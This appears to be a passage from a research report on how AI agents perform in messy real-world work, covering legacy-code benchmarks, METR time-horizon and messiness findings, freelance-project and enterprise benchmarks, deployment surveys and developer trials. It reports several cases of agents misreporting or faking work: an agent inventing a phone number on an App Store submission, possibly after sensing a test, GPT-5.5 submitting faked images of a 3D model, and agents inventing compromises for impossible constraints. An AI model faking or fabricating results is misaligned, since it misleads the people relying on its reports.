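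Factory evaluated 12 combinations of model and harness, with scores ranging from 16.9% for Kimi K2.5 to 42.5% for GPT-5.3-Codex, both in Droid, according to its *Legacy Bench* (2026) results page. Tchourakov and colleagues say the same models score over 70% on two benchmarks of modern code, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Models scored between 0.6 and 3.1 points higher in Droid than in their makers' own harnesses. GPT-5.4, which did badly in LegacyWorld, ranked behind only GPT-5.3-Codex here, scoring 40.7% in Droid and 40.1% in OpenAI's harness.

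The age of the languages doesn't explain the whole gap between 42.5% and 70%, because the tasks also differ. Agents' success rate was about twice as high for fixing bugs as for writing new functions, and about twice as high for writing new functions as for translating programs. A benchmark with more translation would therefore have lower scores in any language. Comparing languages within Legacy-Bench is more informative, though its tasks also vary between languages. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks but only 18.1% of the COBOL tasks. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 are in COBOL.

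In 97% of failures, the agent concluded that it had solved the task. This mistake is easy to make in COBOL. When a Java program fails, it often stops and prints the line where the error occurred, so the agent can correct it. In COBOL, the programmer declares the exact size and format of every field. If an agent gets one of these declarations wrong, the program may still compile, run and print a plausible number. The agent then sees no sign that it should check its work, as with the silent faults in OccuBench's simulated services.

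In one payroll task, an agent's program deducted $275 for health cover instead of $125, which made several totals wrong. The program still passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests, and the agent saw no sign of a problem.

Old programs also exchange data in fixed-width records, where a field's position determines its meaning. If a name should take up 20 characters and the agent writes 19, every later field starts one character early. A person might not notice the missing space, but the next program could read part of the account number as part of the name.

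Legacy-Bench leaves out much of what surrounds such programs at a bank. It runs COBOL in ordinary containers with the open-source compiler GnuCOBOL and only approximates the mainframe's job scheduling, transaction processing and hierarchical database. On a real mainframe, an agent might have to submit a job through a restricted terminal and wait for the result, which would make trial and error slower. But a bank may have years of correct output to compare with, and somebody who knows what the health deduction should be. Each agent also made only one attempt, so the scores don't show what it could achieve with retries.

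### Newer scores on a different test

Factory hasn't updated its results since April, so they don't include the strongest current models. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has newer scores on a related task, translating programs from one programming language to another. Agents translate 30 open-source programs written in modern languages and rewrite 10 COBOL programs in Java. As of 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 35.0%.

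These scores can't be compared directly with Legacy-Bench scores, because Vals AI gives partial credit. A program that passed 24 of 29 tests would score 83% with Vals AI but fail in Legacy-Bench. Perfect scores are still rare. In the 120 translations between modern languages, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that passed every hidden test for any program, and it did so six times.

Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't list COBOL scores separately, but they can be estimated from the overall scores and the scores on modern programs. The modern programs count for three quarters of the overall score and COBOL for one quarter. GPT-5.4 scored 35.0% overall and 23.8% on the modern programs, so its COBOL score was roughly 4 × 35.0 − 3 × 23.8, or 69%. The same calculation gives about 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.4 on the modern programs.

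Many other models also score close to 70% on COBOL. These models differ widely in ability, so the benchmark probably has a ceiling near that score, perhaps because some of its tests are faulty or impossible to pass. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised test suites. The old scores suggest that current models can reproduce much of a COBOL program's behaviour in Java, but they can't measure how quickly models are improving at it.

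### Rules hidden in old forms

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) studies a migration at a real company. The company's system manages shopping malls, has been in use for over twenty years and serves more than 200 clients. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, rewrote 12 features in C#. It had the old source code, a project template and written guidelines, but nobody gave it feedback during the work.

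The researchers listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old features and checked whether the new code did the same thing. Overall, 70% matched. The share was 92% for simple features, such as managing a list of colours, 81% for medium ones and 47% for complex ones. Only two features were complex, so the last figure is weak evidence about complex features in general. The engineer who maintains the system made the list and judged the results. A second engineer agreed with him on 149 of the 160 rules.

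Of the 100 mismatches, 94 were omissions. In 42 cases the agent left out a neighbouring part of the program, such as a data import or a report, and in 52 it skipped a rule, a database operation or a connection to another part of the system. In the other six it implemented something incorrectly. The agent had the files containing the code it left out.

Whether the agent reproduced a rule depended more on where the rule was in the old code than on the size of the feature. Visual Basic 6 programmers often put rules in a form's code, which runs when somebody opens a window or leaves a field. The agent tended to find rules in the main code and overlook those in forms. For example, the old form for product brands filters out invalid records by leaving out any brand whose number isn't greater than zero, but the new version doesn't have this rule. Three of the four medium features kept most of their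 rules in the main code, and the agent reproduced over 90% of the rules in each.

Some omissions would cause serious problems for a company. The old purchasing feature can hold a request and email the people who must approve it, but the new one saves the request without contacting them, so it bypasses approval. Another old feature checks whether a record already exists to decide whether to update it or create a new one. The new version always creates one, so the company's database would eventually fill with duplicates like the second Norvik Tools.

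All 12 migrations together took about an hour and cost $50, so a company could easily afford a second attempt in which a developer points out what is missing. With a reviewer who knows the system, the agent would probably do better than 47%. Finding the omissions would still take somebody's time, because the researchers had to catalogue the old rules by hand to see which were missing.

### When an old fault becomes the specification

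A company can get the signal that COBOL lacks by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing their output. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, by Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026), describes one such method. Both programs run away from the mainframe, with stand-ins for the databases and other systems. Software then searches for inputs that reach as many branches of the old program as possible. When the search gets stuck, an AI agent proposes matching changes to both programs so that the search can reach the blocked code.

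The researchers tried the method on three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. On an internal program that resembles those in production, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches. The Java translation matched the COBOL original in every accepted test. A conventional program had translated the code, so the result supports the checking method but doesn't show that language models can translate COBOL reliably. Errors could also remain in the branches that no test reached.

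A comparison like this treats whatever the old program does as correct, including its faults. Ferenczi and colleagues call some of these faults "broken-as-usual", meaning behaviour that never matched the original product definition but has become part of the product over time. For example, a billing program might drop fractions of a cent when the contract requires rounding. After thirty years, the ledger, the tax reports and the customers' records may all agree with the lower totals. If an agent rewrites the program to round correctly, the new totals won't match any of them.

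Whether an agent should preserve such a fault depends on the job. In a migration, the company usually wants the new program to behave exactly like the old one at first, and Ferenczi and colleagues recommend making improvements only afterwards. In a bug-fixing task, the odd behaviour may be what the agent has to remove. A validator based on the contract would fail an agent that kept the old rounding, and one based on the old program would fail an agent that corrected it. Anyone who generates artificially aged COBOL for a test has to decide which of its faults are now requirements, and either tell the agent or give it a way to find out.

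The same problem affects agents that only enter data. Cristescu and colleagues saw agents "correct" or reformat text that they were supposed to copy exactly. Suppose Norvik Tools' bank holds the account under the misspelt name "Norvick Tools", and the purchasing system uses the same misspelling so that payments go through. An agent that corrects the name could make the next payment fail.

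## Whether messier tasks lower success, and whether the gap is closing

The best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym rose during 2026, but without a tidy version of the same tasks, nobody can tell whether messiness lowers newer models' scores less than it lowered older models'. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR tested several years' worth of models on the same software tasks and rated how messy each task was.

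### Measuring difficulty in human time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. At the short end, a person picks out a shell script from four file names. In one eight-hour task, they make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then had each agent attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve to its results:

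$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

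The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent's chance of success can also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This places it somewhere between Agent A and Agent B in the earlier invoice example.

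In the revised version of the paper, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

How long a task takes a person depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues also tried a handful of real issues from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and agents failed in all 30 attempts. If the same holds in an accounts department, a manager who judges a task by how quickly an experienced clerk does it will expect too much of an agent.

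### What each point of messiness costs

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, giving one point for each that applied. A task gets a point if, for example, the agent has to find information it couldn't have known beforehand, the environment changes while the agent works, or the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. Tasks also get points for using up a limited resource, for a high risk of an early mistake that permanently lowers the score, and for having no ready-made way to check the answer.

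The Norvik Tools task would get several of these points, but no factor directly covers missing permissions or an old interface, and none of METR's tasks requires a mouse.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate its length predicted. Agents did worse on messier tasks, with a slope of −0.081 per point of messiness. Kwa and colleagues describe this as a drop of "roughly 8.1%", which probably means 8.1 percentage points, because their graph of the result shows the actual rate minus the predicted rate. One extra point of messiness would then lower a success rate of 60% to about 52%. Elsewhere in the paper, they divide the difference by the predicted rate, which would lower 60% only to about 55%.

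The R-squared was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. Two tasks with the same length and messiness could still differ a lot in difficulty.

The slope probably understates how much mess lowers success. If a missing manual turns a one-hour task into a two-hour task for people, the curve's predicted success rate for an agent with a two-hour horizon falls from 65% to 50%. An agent that then succeeds half the time matches the prediction, even though the missing manual lowered its success rate by 15 points. The 8.1 points measure only the drop beyond what the extra human time predicts.

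Other problems could make the slope too steep. The researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that this exaggerates the link between messiness and failure. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so an error in the curve for long tasks could look like an effect of mess. Such an error is plausible because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as the time a human needs for a task goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily.

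Kwa and colleagues created a messier version of a task in which the agent had to find a fact in a folder of reports. The original request named the "AR report", and the files had meaningful names. For the messier version, the researchers scrambled the file names and asked the agent to look through all the files. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%.

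The report was actually called "ARA report". With the tidy request, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely. The 16-point difference could be partly chance, since there were only about a hundred runs in all, but the transcripts show how a tidy detail can mislead an agent. The extra time people need when a task is made messier therefore doesn't show how much harder the task has become for an agent.

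### A constant gap and a closing one

Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

In METR's result, scores appear to have risen on both tidy and messy tasks while the gap between them stayed the same. For example, if agents went from 40% to 80% on tidy tasks and from 20% to 60% on messy ones, the gap would still be 20 points. If the messy score rose to 75% instead, the gap would shrink to 5 points.

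Even a shrinking gap doesn't prove that agents have become better at handling mess in particular. Suppose a messy task is always as hard as a tidy task four times as long. The table uses the curve above, with $\beta$ at 0.6, to show how success on one-hour tasks changes as the agent's horizon grows.

| Agent's horizon on tidy tasks | Success on tidy tasks | Success on messy tasks | Gap in percentage points |
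|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% | 8% | 15 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 23% | 27 |
| 4 hours | 77% | 50% | 27 |
| 16 hours | 92% | 77% | 15 |

The handicap is the same in every row, but the gap widens and then narrows, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the last row, the agent still fails on messy tasks almost three times as often as on tidy ones, which would matter more to a finance director than the smaller gap.

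If horizons double every seven months and agents' horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of their horizon on tidy ones, they do messy tasks as well as they did tidy ones 14 months earlier. Slower progress on messy tasks would matter far more. In a forecast by Kwa and colleagues, the horizon grows from o1's 39 minutes to one working month in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by about seven months, while halving the growth rate delays it by 4.8 years.

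Agents may have a roughly constant disadvantage when they work through a graphical interface. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar method to existing benchmarks and found that, as of March 2025, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The desktop estimates were rough because they relied on a single benchmark. METR does not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is also a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

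METR's tasks cover a narrow range of messiness, which limits both findings. If each extra point of messiness lowered success by 8.1 percentage points, raising a task's messiness from 3.2 to 12 would lower its success rate by 71 percentage points, which is impossible for an agent that starts at 60%. The slope must therefore flatten somewhere, but the data don't show where. The finding of equal progress comes from comparing fairly tidy tasks with somewhat messier ones. Progress could be much slower on tasks that score 12, and this experiment would not have detected it.

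### Which tasks agents are good at

In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors published a piece for METR on the limits of time horizons. Individual horizons are very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones. A company that wants to leave payments to an agent needs roughly 99% reliability.

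He also applies the argument about trainable tests to METR's work. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the developers' training environments. Even METR's messier tasks have this problem, because nearly all of them are graded automatically. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole of their work.

If similarity to training explains where agents excel, the tasks they do unexpectedly well should share recognisable features. A researcher tested this in 2026 by having GPT-5.4 inspect METR's longer tasks and grade each one on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled typical training tasks, and whether known methods were enough to solve it. The researcher then compared these grades with how much better or worse four recent models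 did on each task than its length predicted.

The three properties that looked most promising beforehand had small effects, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only one property, whether a task could be done with known methods, was statistically significant, and then just barely and on one measure. The analysis is weak evidence against the training explanation, because nearly all the tasks were automatically graded software problems and may have been too similar to show a difference. GPT-5.4's grades could also be wrong.

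These results don't necessarily contradict the messiness slope. METR added up 16 factors, which can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. The models were also about a year newer, and Kwa and colleagues had warned that their messiness scores would predict less well for later models. Either way, a company can't yet use a checklist of simple properties to predict which of its tasks an agent will fail.

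### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's original tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was soon too few. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

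METR's overall time horizon trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

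METR published its newest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

The update also has more open-ended tasks, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which of two supplier records to trust is a much smaller judgement than designing a useful experiment, so these failures are weak evidence of how an agent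 would handle Norvik Tools. But they suggest that rapid progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over evenly to other work.

### Freelance projects as a second trend

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that tracks AI agents' progress on paid work. It consists of 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. No program can grade this work, so human judges compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

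At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about 6. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents are therefore also improving on tasks without automatic grading.

Better models are only part of the explanation. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July, up from a previous record of 4.17%. The testers had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. They also allowed Fable up to $150 per project. A company could use the same methods, but the rise doesn't measure how much a model would have improved in an unchanged harness.

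The July tests also show why such work is hard to measure. Automatic judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. Human working time also did not reliably predict which projects agents would fail, so METR's curve can't convert these scores into a time horizon.

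The index has no tidy version of each project either, so its rise doesn't show whether mess lowers agents' success less than it used to. Other tests of real work are less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

Freelance projects are also messy in a different way from legacy systems. A client's brief may be vague and the quality of a design hard to judge, but the freelancer receives the necessary files, works on copies with familiar tools and sends back a finished product. Rejecting a logo doesn't change the company's records. An agent that corrects a supplier's bank details works in a live system, where a hidden rule may reverse the change, a colleague may have to approve it, and a mistake may send money to the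 wrong place. An agent could become excellent at freelance projects without encountering these conditions.

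## What deployed agents, surveys and single long trials show

Companies already run agents in live systems. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build these agents how they cope with friction. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with a pilot, and ran an online survey that drew 306 responses. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

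Most of these agents work in short stretches. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

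Small failures compound less when an agent works in short stretches. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and thirty steps about 74% of the time. If a person checks the work after every ten steps and catches every mistake, they correct about one stretch in ten, and no mistake carries over into the next stretch. In practice, reviewers miss some mistakes, and their time costs money.

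Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and experiments that compared versions of the agent on live users. The other five built their own benchmarks. Some teams would have struggled to build a benchmark because each of their customers had different tools, or because they found out about a mistake only when an insurer delayed an approval or somebody lost money.

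Most of the surveyed teams had no test score for their agents, so the survey can't show directly whether tidy tests overstate what agents can do. That would require comparing an agent's test score with its success rate at work.

### Companies remove friction before they deploy

The interviewed teams limit the harm their agents can do in several ways. One team's agent investigates faults in live software but can only read data, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the repair. The same team gives agents a simplified interface that hides the details of the live system. Other teams test every change in a sandbox before it reaches the real system, or give the agent the same access rights as its user. In five of the 20 cases, difficulty connecting to legacy systems and meeting their security requirements limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it.

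This creates a selection effect, because researchers mostly observe agents in places where somebody has already removed the obstacles. Suppose a company has 100 processes. An agent would succeed 90% of the time in the 20 that have clean records and simple access, and 30% of the time in the other 80. If the company uses the agent only in those 20, researchers who study it there will measure a 90% success rate, although its average over all 100 processes would be 42%.

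Restrictions on deployed agents can also hide what they are able to do. A read-only agent given the Norvik Tools job would find both supplier records, work out which one the invoice uses and leave the rest to a clerk. It would look reliable, but nobody would learn whether it could handle the approval rule or the payment hold, because it would never reach them. Similarly, a ten-step limit reflects how much risk a company accepts, and the agent may be able to handle many more steps.

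The sample is also selective. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and through events and courses for agent builders, and their main results exclude projects that never reached a pilot. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, but people who had abandoned theirs would probably have answered differently. The researchers present their figures as evidence of how teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

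The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so companies may allow longer stretches now. But better models won't remove every reason for the limits, because insurers will still take time to respond and old systems will still have the same access rules. One team had to keep older models running because newer ones broke its agent.

### Tests built from real work

Researchers can get closer to practice by building tests from work that companies need done. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks in six fields, drawn from the work of seven companies. The researchers spent about a month with each company and deliberately kept the gaps in the original requests. One company first asked for Word documents to be converted into a structured data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial,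 extracting its rules and checking the result against them.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 64.41 out of 100, the highest of 14 combinations of model and harness. This is an average of scores that often include partial credit, so the agent didn't necessarily complete 64% of the tasks.

Human resources had the lowest scores, with an average of 30.0 across all the combinations and a best score of 38.91. In a typical task, the agent must choose six of 24 applicants for an internship. Some criteria are objective, such as a previous internship of more than three months, and others are subjective, such as a passion for technology. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's choices that the company also made with the share of the company's choices that the agent found. If the company also chose six people, picking names at random would score 25 on average, so a score of 30 on such a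 task is barely better than chance.

Some of the agents' errors may be due to the answer key. It consists of the company's real interview decisions, and a second recruiter might have made different ones. Without a second recruiter's score, it is hard to tell how high a good agent could score.

Agents did much better at procurement tasks, where a program checks whether they found the cheapest parts that meet every constraint. Opus scored 88.09 in two of the harnesses. But when the constraints contradicted each other, most responses invented a compromise instead of reporting that no solution existed. Agents in *World of Workflows* had the same trouble with impossible tasks.

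The harness changed the scores of both models in the table considerably.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 |

Opus scored 11 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 also scored higher in Copilot than in Codex, although OpenAI develops both GPT-5.2 and Codex. A company that chose a model from a test in one harness could get much better or worse results when using it in another.

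Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and report a 95% confidence interval of ±1.83 points. But 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives about ±4.5 with so few runs. Chance could therefore explain the differences between Opus's three best harnesses, but probably not the 11-point gap. Opus also graded many of the tasks and may have favoured its own work, although it agreed with two human experts on 85% and 90% of the points they checked.

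AlphaEval keeps the vagueness of real requests but little of the friction of real systems. The agent receives documents, spreadsheets and code in a sandbox, and the researchers acknowledge that the software around a working agent was hard to reproduce.

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on requests that employees of an AI start-up with more than 100 staff made to its in-house agent from March to May 2026. The researchers recovered 5,291 tasks from these sessions and kept 852 (16%). Their filters checked, among other things, whether the necessary files were available, whether the task depended on a network connection and whether it made sense on its own. They then rewrote each remaining conversation as a single instruction.

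These filters make the tasks reproducible, but they also remove mess. *RealClawBench* (2026), which uses logs from a coding agent, likewise includes only sessions with a recoverable purpose, a starting state that could be rebuilt and a result that could be checked. Either process would probably exclude a request to sort out the Norvik Tools payment, which depends on a live purchasing system and a colleague's approval. Employees also tend to give an agent the work they expect it to manage, so the original 5,291 tasks were probably easier for agents than a random sample of office work.

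The best combination in EnterpriseClawBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex, had a quality score of 0.663 on 120 hand-checked tasks. The score combines fixed checks, such as whether a file opens, with a language model's rating of the content, so it doesn't mean the agent passed 66.3% of the tasks. The model's ratings ranked text work in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.79. For slides, images and other visual work, the correlation was −0.26 in a sample of 24, so those ratings are poor evidence of quality. Outsiders can't check the results because the tasks contain confidential material that the company hasn't released.

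The harness also affected scores here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses but 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Zhong and colleagues read the logs and found that Hermes often blocked the model's actions with approval checks, or cut off a long run before the agent had saved its file. A company's own approval rules could cause similar failures if nobody was available to approve the agent's actions.

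### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

The often-repeated claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots bring no measurable return comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

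The meaning of the 95% figure changes within the report. In the summary, it is first the share of organisations that get no return from generative AI, then in effect the share of pilots that don't earn millions. The underlying figures appear to be the shares of organisations that reached each stage with two types of tool.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
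| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Only 20% of the organisations piloted a task-specific tool, and 5% succeeded with one. The failure rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 75%, not 95%. For general-purpose chatbots, it was 20%. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations in the interviews, the 5% is two or three organisations.

The definition of success also varies. The note under the chart of these figures defines a successful task-specific tool as one that users or executives said had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. According to the appendix, success instead requires deployment beyond a pilot with measurable targets, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to end by about December 2024 to have six months of results. Such pilots used models that are now about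 two years old.

A tool can be useful even if a company's accounts show no return from it. If a clerk uses a chatbot to finish a report an hour early, for example, the accounts may not reflect it. Employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% had bought a subscription. Challapally and colleagues describe their figures as only "directionally accurate", because they come from individual interviews and not from company records.

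The claim shows even less about agents, because the study covers generative AI tools in general, from chatbots to contract analysis, and doesn't report a separate success rate for agents. It presents agents that remember and learn as the solution to the failures it describes. NANDA builds infrastructure for such agents, so its researchers have an interest in that conclusion.

The interviews are more useful for showing what goes wrong. One executive complained that "most vendors don't get how our approvals or data flows work". Others said that tools failed in unusual cases or needed the same background information every time. These complaints match the hidden rules and missing knowledge in the enterprise benchmarks, but nobody measured how many of the failures those problems caused.

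### Developers with and without AI

METR has tested AI's usefulness in randomised trials, which give firmer evidence than interviews. But the trials measure how quickly people work with AI, not how well an agent works alone.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

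That result is dated because the models are several generations old, but it's still a useful warning. A tool that saves a newcomer hours of searching may do little for someone who already knows where everything is.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

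| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests that AI now saves time, but both of its confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. Pay also fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk having to work without AI.

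Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a developer's work and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the time overall. If the developer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero. METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit because developers kept such tasks out of it. The survey of deployed agents has the opposite bias, because companies give agents the tasks that suit them.

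Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

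The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. The task is also easy to score because anyone can measure whether a script runs faster, while a clerk who has to choose between two supplier records has no such measurement to go by.

### One app in the App Store

A single long trial can follow an agent through a live system in more detail than a survey can. In the App Store trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked for a simple iPhone app because they were more interested in the steps after programming. A developer has to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review.

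The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that supports long-running tasks. It had its own virtual Mac with extensive permissions, as well as email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers spent about eight working hours setting this up and did two dry runs, neither of which involved Apple's submission or review process. The setup removed much of the friction of missing access before the trial began.

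The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. This cost about $25 of the $1,000 total. The agent then checked for Apple's decision every few minutes until Apple approved the app ten days later. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, and its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

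The agent couldn't find the Apple credentials it had received earlier and needed help. Of the five interventions, the researchers considered only this one unnecessary. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers when it should have asked for a real one, possibly because it had detected that it was in a test. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the false number only when they reviewed the logs later. The sound switch in the finished app doesn't work.

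A validator that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success. The invented phone number did no apparent harm, but an agent that makes up details to complete a form could also make up a missing value in a supplier's record.

One success shows that the agent could take an app through a real company's approval process with little help. That result was enough for the researchers to warn Apple, four weeks before publishing, that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

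A single successful trial proves very little about how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate would succeed in a single attempt one time in 20, so one success rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the agent would have to succeed in 29 independent attempts in a row, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. At $1,000 per attempt, that would cost $29,000.

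Whether a low success rate matters depends on the user. At $25 per submission, a spammer with a 5% success rate would pay about $500 for each published app, plus the cost of monitoring, as long as Apple didn't close the account. A finance director could not use an agent with the same success rate, because it would fail to pay 19 invoices out of 20.

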